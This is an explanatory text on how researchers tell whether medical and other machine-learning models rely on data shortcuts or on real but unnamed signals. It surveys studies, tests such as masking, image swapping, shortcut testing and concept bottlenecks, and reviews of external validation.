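All the English mammograms came from machines made by Hologic. Avendano, Marino and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*, tested Mirai at a private hospital in Mexico that also used machines made by IMS:

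| Machines | Women | Later developed cancer | Concordance index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic | 2,425 | 65 | 0.63 (0.55–0.70) |
| IMS | 685 | 11 | 0.55 (0.41–0.69) |

The IMS result is based on eleven cancers, too few to tell whether Mirai did no better than chance or worked as well as it did on the Hologic machines. The Hologic result is more informative because it is lower than in any of the five-country tests, even though the make of machine was familiar. One possible reason is that the Mexican study included women with breast implants or previous breast surgery, and about 14% of the women had already had breast cancer. Surgery on one breast creates the kind of asymmetry that Mirai responds to. Avendano and colleagues did not test this explanation.

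### Mug shots and judges' decisions

The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan developed a way for people to name what a network has learned. They applied it to how American judges decide, soon after an arrest, whether to jail the defendant until trial. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another crime. The data came from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges jailed 23% of defendants.

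A network that received only the mug shot predicted the judge's decision with an AUC of 0.625. A model that also used the charge, criminal record, age and sex reached 0.780. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the mug shot alone achieved 45% of the larger model's improvement over that (0.125 of 0.280). Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest mug-shot scores 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest, while the jailing rates for violent and non-violent charges differed by 4.8 points.

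The researchers then tried to reproduce the network's scores from facial features that people already knew about. Volunteers rated the photographs for skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Others looked at pairs of defendants and guessed which one the judge had jailed, to capture anything people sense but have not put into words. Together with age, sex and race, these measures explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's scores, and sex alone explained 19.5%.

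Much of the network's predictive power also remained after accounting for the known features. Demographic facts and the psychological ratings alone predicted judges' decisions with an AUC of 0.586. Adding the network's score raised the AUC to 0.633.

### Naming features by morphing faces

To find out what else the network was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan compared artificial faces rather than those of real defendants, because two real faces differ in many ways, most of them irrelevant. Using a second network that generates faces, they started with one face and altered it step by step in whatever direction most increased or decreased the predicted chance of jail. This process, called morphing, produced pairs of faces that were as similar as possible except in their scores.

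Volunteers recruited online guessed which face in each of these pairs had the higher score. They earned more for correct answers and learned after each guess whether they had been right. At first they did only slightly better than chance, but they soon got nearly 70% right. The researchers then asked them to describe the difference. Many gave the same answer, which the researchers called "well-groomed".

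A separate group rated real mug shots for grooming, without seeing the morphed pairs, and their ratings correlated with the network's scores. Ludwig and Mullainathan then made new pairs that differed in score but not in grooming. This time the volunteers described the difference as a wider or puffier face, or as being "heavy-faced". Well-groomed defendants and heavy-faced defendants were both more likely to be released. The jailing rate differed by 5.5 percentage points between the best- and worst-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the most and least heavy-faced.

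Ludwig and Mullainathan used volunteers because researchers who inspect such pairs themselves may find whatever they expect, and agreement among strangers is harder to dismiss. The features were also new to staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society, whose work involves these hearings.

In a further experiment, volunteers acting as judges saw a defendant's criminal record and a mug shot that the researchers had randomly morphed to look more or less well-groomed or heavy-faced. They chose to jail the less groomed and less heavy-faced defendants more often. Because the changes were random, this shows that such features can influence a decision, at least among people who are not judges.

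Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that the procedure can't produce a wholly new concept, because volunteers can name only features they can see and already have words for. Grooming and facial width are ordinary ideas that nobody had thought to connect with jailing decisions. If someone had included them in the baseline from the start, neither would have counted as an unnamed signal. Much of what the network uses still has no description.

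### A real signal that nobody should follow

Because the mug-shot network predicts what judges do rather than what they should do, its accuracy would be a reason to follow its predictions only if judges were using faces to assess risk correctly. Ludwig and Mullainathan used a calculation to check whether they were.

Judges' jailing rate rose by 0.61 percentage points for each extra point of predicted rearrest risk, and by 0.70 points for each extra point in the mug-shot score. If judges used the face only as a clue to risk, each extra point in the mug-shot score would have to correspond to about 1.14 points of extra risk (0.70/0.61). Among the defendants whom judges released, it corresponded to only 0.61 points of extra risk. The face was therefore linked to rearrest, but only about half as strongly as it would need to be to justify the judges' behaviour.

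Nobody can observe whether the jailed defendants would have been rearrested. But for the overall figure to reach 1.14, the link between face and risk would have to be nearly five times as strong among jailed defendants as among those released. Rearrest is an imperfect measure, since police may also respond to a person's appearance. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the network has probably picked up errors by judges.

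The network detects something that does seem to affect the outcome it was trained to predict, so it is not using a shortcut like recognizing the scanner or hospital an image came from. But a court that adopted its predictions would repeat the judges' mistakes, though it could learn a lot from the network if it wanted to correct them. Medical labels that come from doctors' decisions, such as who got a scan or an operation, raise the same problem. The knee study avoided it by using patients' own reports.

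### Learning to see sex in the eye

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google showed that a network could tell a person's sex from ordinary photographs of the retina, with an AUC of 0.97. Eye specialists had not thought they could do this themselves. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* also lists age, smoking and blood pressure among the things networks can predict from such photographs.

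A data-collection shortcut is a less likely explanation here than in the COVID-19 studies. A model could infer a patient's sex from the camera used only if clinics photographed men and women on different equipment, or at least if the proportion of men differed greatly between cameras. Predicting sex, like predicting race, has little use in itself, but it shows that the retina contains differences between the sexes that specialists had overlooked.

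Delavari and colleagues later tried to identify them. They used heat maps from a network trained on the task to list 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. They then tested these differences on photographs they hadn't used to make the list, and retested those that passed on another set. Five held up, including that men's eyes had blood vessels that were longer in total and branched more, and a darker area around the optic nerve.

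The researchers then taught the differences to a group of ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance at telling the sexes apart. Afterwards the doctors did significantly better, but they did not match the network, so the five features are probably only part of what it uses. Still, researchers identified part of this signal in about five years. Nine of the 14 ideas failed, which is a good reason not to trust a heat map and a plausible story by themselves.

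### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It became far stronger than any person. Schut and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from it that human players lacked.

They represented a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal features that separates the line of play it prefers from the lines it rejects. They kept a concept only if a second network could learn it from example positions and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than it fitted games by human masters. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions, though the sample is small and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Unlike the volunteers who looked at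 mug shots, the grandmasters did not need to put the pattern into words, so this method can in principle convey an idea that has no name.

Chess leaves much less room for the shortcuts that affect medical data. The program generates its own positions, so a model can't exploit differences between the hospitals that supplied the data. The board shows nearly everything that matters, so no hidden variable, such as a doctor's suspicion, affects both the input and the result. The rules decide who has won, whereas a medical label may depend on a radiologist's wording or on which patients got a test. Anyone who doubts a move can also test it by playing on from the position, repeatedly and against any opponent.

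AlphaZero's ideas could still be wrong in places. Because it trained only against itself, it may have habits that work against its own style of play but fail against another. Stronger opponents can expose such a habit within a few games, while a shortcut in a hospital's data may go unnoticed for years. The chess result is therefore good evidence that machines can have knowledge that people lack and can learn, but weak evidence about how often a medical model's advantage comes from such knowledge.

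### Criteria for an unnamed signal

These cases suggest four things to ask of a pattern that someone proposes as an unnamed signal:

1. *Does it survive controls?* The pattern should still predict the outcome among people who are alike in every nameable respect that researchers can record, including how staff made the image.
2. *Does it transfer?* It should predict at places that share neither the equipment nor the routines of those that supplied the training data.
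3. *Does intervention support it?* Changing the pattern alone should change the model's output. Better still, changing it in the world should change the outcome.
4. *Can people learn it?* After seeing examples, people should be able to recognise it in new cases.

The first two are not enough on their own. The Adelaide hip model survived matching, but it detected fractures, which have long had a name. The race signal in chest X-rays survives many controls and transfers to new hospitals, but part of it comes from how staff take the images. The knee signal does fairly well on both counts, though the only new sites it was tested on were part of the same study.

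Some interventions can prove more than others. Mirroring a mammogram showed that Mirai depends on asymmetry, but it could not show that asymmetry is related to cancer. The same experiment would have worked on a model that relied on a marker beside one breast. Randomly morphing mug shots showed more, because it changed what people decided. For the knee, an equivalent test would be a trial of whether treating the features behind the network's score relieves pain, but somebody would first have to identify those features.

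Teaching people to recognise the pattern is the least essential of the four. People can learn to recognise a hospital's markers as well as signs of disease, so a pattern isn't necessarily medically meaningful just because people can learn it. A real pattern may also be unteachable because it is spread across thousands of pixels too faintly for anyone to see. Teaching is mainly useful because researchers can then add the pattern to the interpretable baseline. If radiologists learned to rate the asymmetry that AsymMirai highlights, for example, researchers could add their ratings to age and family history and measure how much of Mirai's advantage remained.

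## Tests that separate a shortcut from a real signal

An external test misses any shortcut that also works at the new hospital, and matching controls only for recorded variables. Other tests examine the training data, the images or the model itself.

### Auditing the data before training

G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, looks for possible shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. It scores each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, on utility and detectability (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*).

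Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label:

utility = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*A*),

where *Y* is the label, *A* is the attribute and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The formula subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known from the uncertainty beforehand. In the earlier example, where 40 of 100 patients are ill at one hospital and 10 of 100 at the other, knowing the hospital reduces the uncertainty from 0.81 bits to 0.72, so its utility is 0.09. That looks small, but a model that recognised only the hospital had an AUC of 0.70. (G-AUDIT also rescales its scores and adjusts them for chance, so they are not in bits.)

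Detectability is how well a network can identify the attribute from the image. The researchers train a network to do this separately on images with and without the disease. Otherwise, a network that recognised cancer could appear to detect any attribute that is more common among cancer patients. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), a forerunner of G-AUDIT, demonstrated this problem by assigning random tags to skin images, more often for malignant lesions, without changing the images. Networks still predicted the tags well above chance, but the apparent detectability vanished once the analysis accounted for the diagnosis.

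Drenkow and colleagues audited ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin lesion images, using the labels malignant and benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Networks could detect each image's original height and width even after the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. The original dimensions probably indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. A clinic can leave other traces. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a cancer clinic whose images often contain the rulers that staff use to track growths.

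To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images and varied how strongly it was linked to malignancy. They then tested the networks on images where the link was reversed. When the mark had been as strongly linked to malignancy as the riskiest real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and links seldom reverse completely.

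High scores on both measures show that a shortcut is available, not that any model uses it. Someone with medical knowledge also has to judge whether the attribute is a shortcut. Age, for example, is a legitimate risk factor for skin cancer. G-AUDIT can't score an attribute that nobody recorded. Zhang and colleagues' networks for contrast and sharpness didn't need recorded attributes, but the researchers still had to think of checking those attributes.

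### Hiding the relevant part of the image

A model that diagnoses lung disease from the lungs should fail when they are hidden. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mask of truth* on 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection. They trained networks on whole images, on images without the lungs and on images with only the lungs. They cut along the outline of the lungs in some versions and along a box around them in others.

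With the whole box blacked out in both training and testing, the AUC was still 0.74 for pneumonia and at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs. A logistic regression that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.60 and 0.72, so the rest of the film evidently contained more than those three facts. Networks trained on whole films did better on films without lungs than on films with only lungs. A radiology resident who looked at films without lungs found only 2 of the 35 conditions present.

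These results strongly suggest shortcuts, but real signs of disease can also lie outside the lungs, such as in the heart or in fluid that may be visible just beyond the lungs' outline. Networks trained on images without the lungs scored only 0.51 to 0.63 on films from another collection, so most of what they had learned didn't transfer.

Hiding a region is a less useful test for an unnamed signal, because nobody knows where it should be. Sourget and colleagues mention an earlier study in which networks detected glaucoma well from retinal photographs without the optic disc, the area doctors examine. The networks could have used a shortcut or a real sign of glaucoma elsewhere in the eye.

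The researchers' own glaucoma networks behaved more as they should, with an AUC of 0.68 on whole photographs, 0.78 on the disc alone and 0.44 when a box containing the disc was removed. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in only one of the two groups, the network trained on discs separated ill and healthy eyes perfectly. It was evidently responding to the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. Masking the surroundings therefore can't reveal a shortcut inside the region that remains.

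### Removing or swapping the whole image

Some newer models answer written questions about images, so researchers can remove the image and keep the question. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, did this with questions from two medical journals. These are GPT-5's scores:

| Questions | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 80.9% | 67.6% |
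| *JAMA* | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| 175 questions that clinicians agreed require the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |

A written case description can be enough for a diagnosis, so the first two rows don't necessarily show a fault. The last row is more worrying, because the model scored above the 20% expected from guessing even without images. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, the score without images fell to 20%. The model had apparently been using associations between the question and its answer options, some of which it may have memorised from the internet.

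In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On a held-out test, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. Four leading 2025 models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were missing.

One proposed test drops any question that at least one of the compared models can answer without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions from three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's score on a microscopy benchmark fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The lower score understates how much the model gets from images, because the filter also removes questions the models guessed correctly and keeps those whose wording points to a wrong answer. That is probably why the score is below the 20% expected from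 guessing among five options.

A model's score without images also depends on how it responds when an image is missing. GPT-4o got 3.4% of the 175 questions right because it often refused to answer. GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, avoid this problem by keeping the question, such as whether there is fluid around the lungs, and replacing the X-ray with another patient's. The correct answer for the new X-ray is either the same as before or the opposite. A perfect model would always keep its original correct answer if it still applied and change it if it didn't.

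| Model | Correct answers changed, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier that receives no text | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question and got 47.9% of the full question set right. A language model that received no images scored 55.3%, ahead of both LLaVA-Med and Mistral. On one set of questions in which every finding was present, it scored 91.8% because it nearly always answered yes.

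The swap shows whether the answers depend on the image, but the new X-ray contains shortcuts of its own. For example, an X-ray with a collapsed lung is more likely to show a chest drain. Among the four systems that used the image, the difference between the two rates ranged from 22.7 to 41.8 percentage points, and from 16.1 to 33.5 when all the X-rays for a question had the same view. Part of the effect may therefore have come from the view, though the smaller set of questions could also explain the change.

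### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, test whether a network uses information about an attribute by changing how much of it the network encodes and checking whether its errors change too. For age, the procedure is:

1. Build a network with shared layers and two outputs, one for the disease and one for age.
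2. Train many versions of it. In some, the age output pushes the shared layers to keep more information about age, and in others it pushes them to discard it.
3. Freeze each version and measure how accurately a simple model can predict age from its features.
4. Measure how much each version's rates of detection and false alarms vary with patients' age.
5. Across all versions, calculate the correlation between the amount of age information and the unevenness of the errors.

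The researchers trained 125 versions of a model to detect fluid around the lungs on NIH X-rays. They repeated this on two subsets of the data, one in which patients with and without fluid differed more in age and one in which their ages were similar. A positive correlation means that versions with more age information made more uneven errors.

| Training data | Age difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
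| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Skewed | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
| Balanced | close to 0 | −0.12 (not significant) |

The test gave the strongest result where the researchers had made a shortcut most useful. Measuring only how much age information a model contained would have been misleading, because among versions from which age could be predicted to within about nine years, performance varied by 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by 47% after skewed training.

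Brown and colleagues also tested whether networks use race when detecting an enlarged heart, a question most of the race studies left open. The correlation was 0.47, and some versions had errors that were more even across racial groups than the original network's, without a lower AUC. This is good evidence that training on these X-rays can produce a shortcut based on race.

A skin network, by contrast, missed acne more often in older patients but showed no clear sign of using age as a shortcut. It encoded age strongly, and patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, yet changing the amount of age information had no significant effect on the errors (*p* = 0.07). The errors more likely have another cause, such as acne looking different in older people, though a result this close to significance doesn't rule out a weak shortcut.

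Shortcut testing requires a record of the attribute and repeated training, so it is better suited to evaluating a method of building models than a single finished model. It doesn't measure how much of the AUC comes from the shortcut. Because it looks for uneven errors, it could also miss a cue that changes performance equally for everyone. Anyone tracing a residual should therefore also check whether the AUC falls as information about the attribute is removed.

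### Comparing weights

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* describes a test that requires only one trained network. As with the fetal ultrasound images, the test compares the network's weights for its own task with those for the suspected attribute. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two sets of weights point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

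In the earlier network with two features, lung cloudiness and bone density, a pneumonia score that uses only cloudiness has weights (1, 0), and an age classifier that uses only bone density has weights (0, 1). Their similarity is 0. If the pneumonia score also subtracts half the bone density, its weights become (1, −0.5) and the similarity is −0.45.

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* applies the method to a network that predicts premature birth from ultrasound images of the cervix. The weights for predicting premature birth were moderately similar to those for cervical length, a well-established risk factor, and only weakly similar to those for the scanner. They were also moderately similar to the weights for pixel spacing, which the network receives as an input. The strong similarity with the weights for birth weight is weak evidence, because the birth weight classifier performed poorly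 (AUC 0.61).

High similarity between two tasks' classifier weights doesn't show which task depends on the other. Low similarity is also not enough to rule out a shortcut, although the paper treats it as if it were. Suppose one feature is cloudiness plus scanner noise and the other is cloudiness alone. Subtracting the second from the first isolates the noise, so the scanner classifier has weights (1, −1). If the pneumonia score adds the two features, its weights are (1, 1). The similarity is 0, but the pneumonia score still changes with the scanner.

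### Concept bottlenecks and side channels

In a concept bottleneck model, one part, *g*, scores an image *x* for named concepts, such as cloudy lungs or an enlarged heart, and another part, *f*, makes the prediction from those scores:

prediction = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

A hybrid version adds a side channel, *r*, a black box that gets its information directly from the image:

prediction = *f*(*g*(*x*)) + *r*(*x*).

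The performance that the side channel adds is a direct measure of a residual.

The bottleneck can also pass on information other than the concepts, a problem called leakage. Suppose a network gives cloudy lungs a score of 0.9 at hospital A and 0.8 at hospital B, and clear lungs 0.2 and 0.1. Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept looks accurate, but the model can use the difference between hospitals to rank patients at A above similar patients at B. This can happen when researchers train both parts of the model together, because the concept scores also adapt to the final label. Rounding the scores to yes or no removes the difference here, but a long list of yes-or-no answers could together still reveal the hospital. Having a radiologist rate the concepts is a stronger check.

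*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) presents a bottleneck model called KnoBo. A language model uses medical literature to generate 150 yes-or-no questions about an image, such as whether the lungs look hazy. Another language model answers the questions from written reports on a separate set of images. The researchers use those answers to train a simple classifier for each question, then combine the 150 scores in a linear model. A penalty discourages weights whose sign conflicts with the one a language model predicts from medical knowledge.

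They tested KnoBo on ten confounded datasets. In each one, the images with and without a condition came from different groups in training, such as men and women, and the groups were reversed in the test. They also used ten ordinary datasets with random splits. The table shows average accuracy:

| Model | Training link holds | Training link reversed | Ordinary datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chest X-rays** | | | |
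| Large image network, fully trained | 96.7% | 17.0% | 70.2% |
| Linear model on black-box features | 95.2% | 30.7% | 73.8% |
| Bottleneck with side channel | 95.2% | 30.6% | 74.7% |
| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 73.1% |
| **Skin lesions** | | | |
| Large image network, fully trained | 95.6% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| Linear model on black-box features | 91.9% | 52.1% | 82.8% |
| Bottleneck with side channel | 92.2% | 52.0% | 81.7% |
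| KnoBo | 86.0% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

KnoBo held up much better when the link was reversed. On ordinary datasets, it was 1.6 points behind the best model for X-rays and 6.2 points behind for skin lesions. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger gap to a lack of suitable training data. The skin images had no written reports, so an AI model wrote their captions.

The side-channel model did almost exactly as well as the linear black box when the link was reversed, so its named concepts gave it no protection. On ordinary X-rays it beat KnoBo by 1.6 points, and some of that lead could come from real signal. The comparison is imperfect because the two models scored the concepts differently.

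KnoBo was still vulnerable to shortcuts. When the X-rays with and without disease came from different collections, its accuracy fell from 91.6% to 52.3% once the pairing was reversed. Its concept classifiers were never trained on the final labels, which makes leakage less likely, but they use black-box features that can carry traces of the collection. Some concepts may also have actually been more common in one collection. Two medical students rated how easily they could verify a sample of the X-ray concepts in an image, giving an average of 2.8 out of 4, so some concept scores may not measure what their names suggest.

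### Separating disease features from shortcut features

Another approach keeps the black-box model but divides its features into one set for the disease and another for the suspected shortcut. During training, a penalty discourages statistical dependence between the two sets. Müller and Berens compared several such penalties with simpler remedies, including rebalancing and adversarial training. Rebalancing repeats rare combinations of disease and shortcut during training. Adversarial training rewards a network for making the shortcut unpredictable from its features.

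In their chest X-ray test, the disease was fluid around the lungs and the shortcut was the patient's sex. The two went together in 95% of the training films. The last column shows how often a simple classifier could identify sex from the disease features, where guessing gives 50%:

| Method | AUC, no link in test | AUC, link reversed | Sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
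| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Distance correlation penalty | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation penalty and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information penalty | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Rebalancing almost matched the best AUC but left much more information about sex in the disease features. Adding the distance correlation penalty to separate the features further helped more on eye scans, where the shortcut was an artificial filter. When the filter's link to the label was reversed, the penalty raised the score from 0.90 with rebalancing alone to 0.98.

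These methods can also serve as a test. If a deep model keeps its advantage after researchers remove a suspected shortcut, that shortcut doesn't explain the advantage. Researchers have to check that the removal worked, since the distance correlation penalty achieved little on its own. They also need a record of the shortcut and some training cases where it doesn't occur with its usual outcome.

### One residual taken through the tests

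Suppose a deep model uses chest X-rays to predict who will develop heart failure within five years. The baseline contains age, sex, blood pressure, diabetes and smoking. The researchers measure what the deep model adds to the baseline, as in the COVID-19 audio study. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Baseline AUC | AUC with deep model added | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
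| Add the hospital department to the baseline | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Crop the X-rays to the heart and lungs | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Reduce the scanner information in the network | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Add named concepts to the baseline | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Test at another hospital | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.03 |

A dataset audit flags the department and the scanner. Doctors already know the department, and it reflects how ill a doctor thought the patient was, so the researchers add it to the baseline. They leave out the scanner for now because its link with heart failure probably won't hold elsewhere.

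With the heart and lungs hidden, a network still predicted heart failure better than chance. Retraining the model on cropped X-rays lowered its score by 0.01. The lost 0.01 may have come from markers at the edge of the film, but it could also have come from a real sign in the neck or shoulders.

One test for a shortcut is to train versions of the network with less and less information about the scanner. Here, the errors become more even across scanners and the AUC drops by another 0.01. The final weights have little in common with the weights that predict the scanner, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the network no longer relies on it. Removing the scanner information might also have removed some fine detail that mattered.

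They then train a concept bottleneck on 150 named signs, round its scores to yes or no to limit leakage, and add them to the baseline. These scores account for a further 0.01. A radiologist's ratings might account for more, because the automatic scores contain errors.

At another hospital, the deep model's advantage is still 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.05. The interval excludes zero, but the individual 0.01 steps are too small to interpret with much confidence.

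The remaining 0.03 could be an unnamed signal. It could also come from something nobody recorded. Suppose staff at both hospitals let frail patients sit for their X-rays, and sitting slightly changes how the heart looks. If 40% of the people who later develop heart failure sat, compared with 15% of the others, recognising the posture would be enough to raise the AUC from 0.78 to about 0.81. (This assumes that the baseline scores follow bell curves of equal width and that, within each group, sitting is unrelated to them.)

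None of the tests would rule this out. The audit has no column for posture, cropping leaves the heart in view, and shortcut testing requires a record of who sat. The concept list may not include posture, and testing at the second hospital wouldn't help because staff there have the same habit. Morphing the X-rays might reveal it, but only if someone recognised the change as a difference in posture. If staff recorded who sat, researchers could add posture to the baseline and measure how much of the 0.03 remained.

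## How often the advantage is a shortcut

Nobody appears to have run tests like these on a representative sample of deep models, so there is no direct count of how often their advantage comes from a shortcut. Reviewers have instead counted related problems: badly designed studies, models that do worse at other hospitals, unfair comparisons with simple models, and leakage. Shortcuts contribute to some of these problems, but all of them have other causes too.

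### COVID-19 imaging studies

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) looked for models from the first year of the pandemic that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. They found 2,212 papers, kept 415 after an initial screening and reviewed 62 in detail. They judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

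This doesn't mean that all 62 relied on shortcuts. The 2020 preprint by Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, which covers 61 papers, gives the reasons for the verdict. The reviewers checked for bias in the participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis, and found 54 papers at high risk in at least one of these. Participants were the most common problem, with 45 papers at high risk. Some teams used public collections to which anyone could contribute images, so nobody could be sure that the patients had COVID-19. Others left out part of a dataset without explaining their choices well enough for anyone to repeat them.

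The flaw closest to a shortcut was a comparison group very unlike the COVID-19 patients, such as children. The preprint cites 13 papers with this flaw, about a fifth of the total. The share of models that actually used a shortcut could be lower, because a model may ignore an available cue, or higher, because a table of patients' ages won't reveal differences in markers or scanners. In 38 papers a deep network had extracted the features, and the reviewers recorded that they couldn't judge whether those features were biased. They assessed the papers without testing the models, and only seven papers came with a trained model they could have tested.

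Forty-seven papers reported only internal tests. Of the 13 that reported an external test, one used a dataset that contained the model's training data.

### Performance at other hospitals

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covers 86 algorithms tested both internally and externally. Seventy of them (81%) did worse on the external data. Performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

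The 81% is the least informative of these figures, because it includes tiny drops. About half of all algorithms would do slightly worse on new data by luck alone. Luck should also produce about as many large rises as large falls, but the percentages in AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* imply that only four algorithms improved by 0.05 or more. So luck can't explain most of the 42 large falls, but that doesn't mean shortcuts caused them. None of the study characteristics that Yu and colleagues examined was associated with the size of the change. They also advise caution about algorithms that did better on external data, since leakage or an unrepresentative dataset could be responsible.

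A more recent review had very little to work with. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for CT and MRI studies published between 2022 and mid-2025, and only six qualified. Of the 290 papers that they rejected at the first screening, 211 had no external validation, even though their search terms included "external validation" and "multicenter". The median fall in AUC was about 0.03, but only four of the six studies reported an AUC for both tests. (The review is also careless in places. Its table lists a model for scans of the nasopharynx as detecting prostate cancer.)

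The largest drop in that review was for a model that detects neck fractures, whose specificity fell from 94% to 70% when researchers tested it on older trauma patients. Its sensitivity hardly changed. Age-related changes in bone or poorer scans could have caused the extra false alarms even if the model used no shortcut.

Validation is still weak in pathology too. Jang, Yim and Lee (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, reviewed 110 studies that inferred molecular features of digestive-system cancers from microscope slides. Forty-two predicted microsatellite instability. The reviewers found the results promising but the validation limited, and they could not pool the scores because the studies differed too much. At least one team trained its model to discard traces of the project and patient that a slide came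 from.

Jang and colleagues checked, for example, whether each study kept all of a patient's slides in either the training or the test data, and whether it had an independent test cohort. Their listed checks don't include a comparison with tumour grade or any other interpretable baseline, so their review can't show how much the models in these 110 studies add to what pathologists already record.

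### Comparisons with logistic regression

A deep model may have no real advantage to explain in the first place. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, extracted 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine-learning methods from 58 papers on medical prediction. They considered a comparison to be at high risk of bias if the answer to any of these questions was yes or unclear:

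1. Was the test of performance biased?
2. Did the researchers select variables in advance for only one of the methods?
3. Did they treat continuous measurements, such as age, differently?
4. Did the methods receive different inputs?
5. Did the researchers correct for a rare outcome in only one of them?

Christodoulou and colleagues measured the difference in logit(AUC), which is the natural logarithm of AUC/(1 − AUC). The last column below converts their results into the AUC that machine learning would reach where logistic regression scores 0.75:

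| Risk of bias | Comparisons | Machine learning's lead in logit(AUC), with 95% interval | Equivalent AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71–0.78) |
| High | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79–0.83) |

On average, machine learning did better only in comparisons that may have been unfair. Some of its lead in the second row could still be real, because a comparison counted as high-risk even if the paper was just unclear. The interval in the first row is also consistent with a real advantage of up to about 0.03.

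The review is good evidence for Rudin's claim that complex models gain little when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table. The typical study had 19 candidate inputs and 1,250 patients. But the review excluded models that made predictions for individual images, and most of its neural networks had a single hidden layer, so it can't show how often a deep image model's advantage is real.

### Leakage and civil wars

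Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reviews that found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers in total. They define leakage broadly as any spurious link between inputs and outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. This definition covers some shortcuts. In one of their examples, pneumonia models trained at one hospital failed at another.

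Kapoor and Narayanan also checked one field themselves. Political scientists had reported that complex models were far better than logistic regression at predicting civil wars from facts such as national income and poverty rates. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers with a proper test set and complete code and data, and looked for errors in the text and code. Four papers had errors, the same four that claimed complex models were clearly better. One had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two had incorrectly reused a dataset with values already filled in, and one had used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome.

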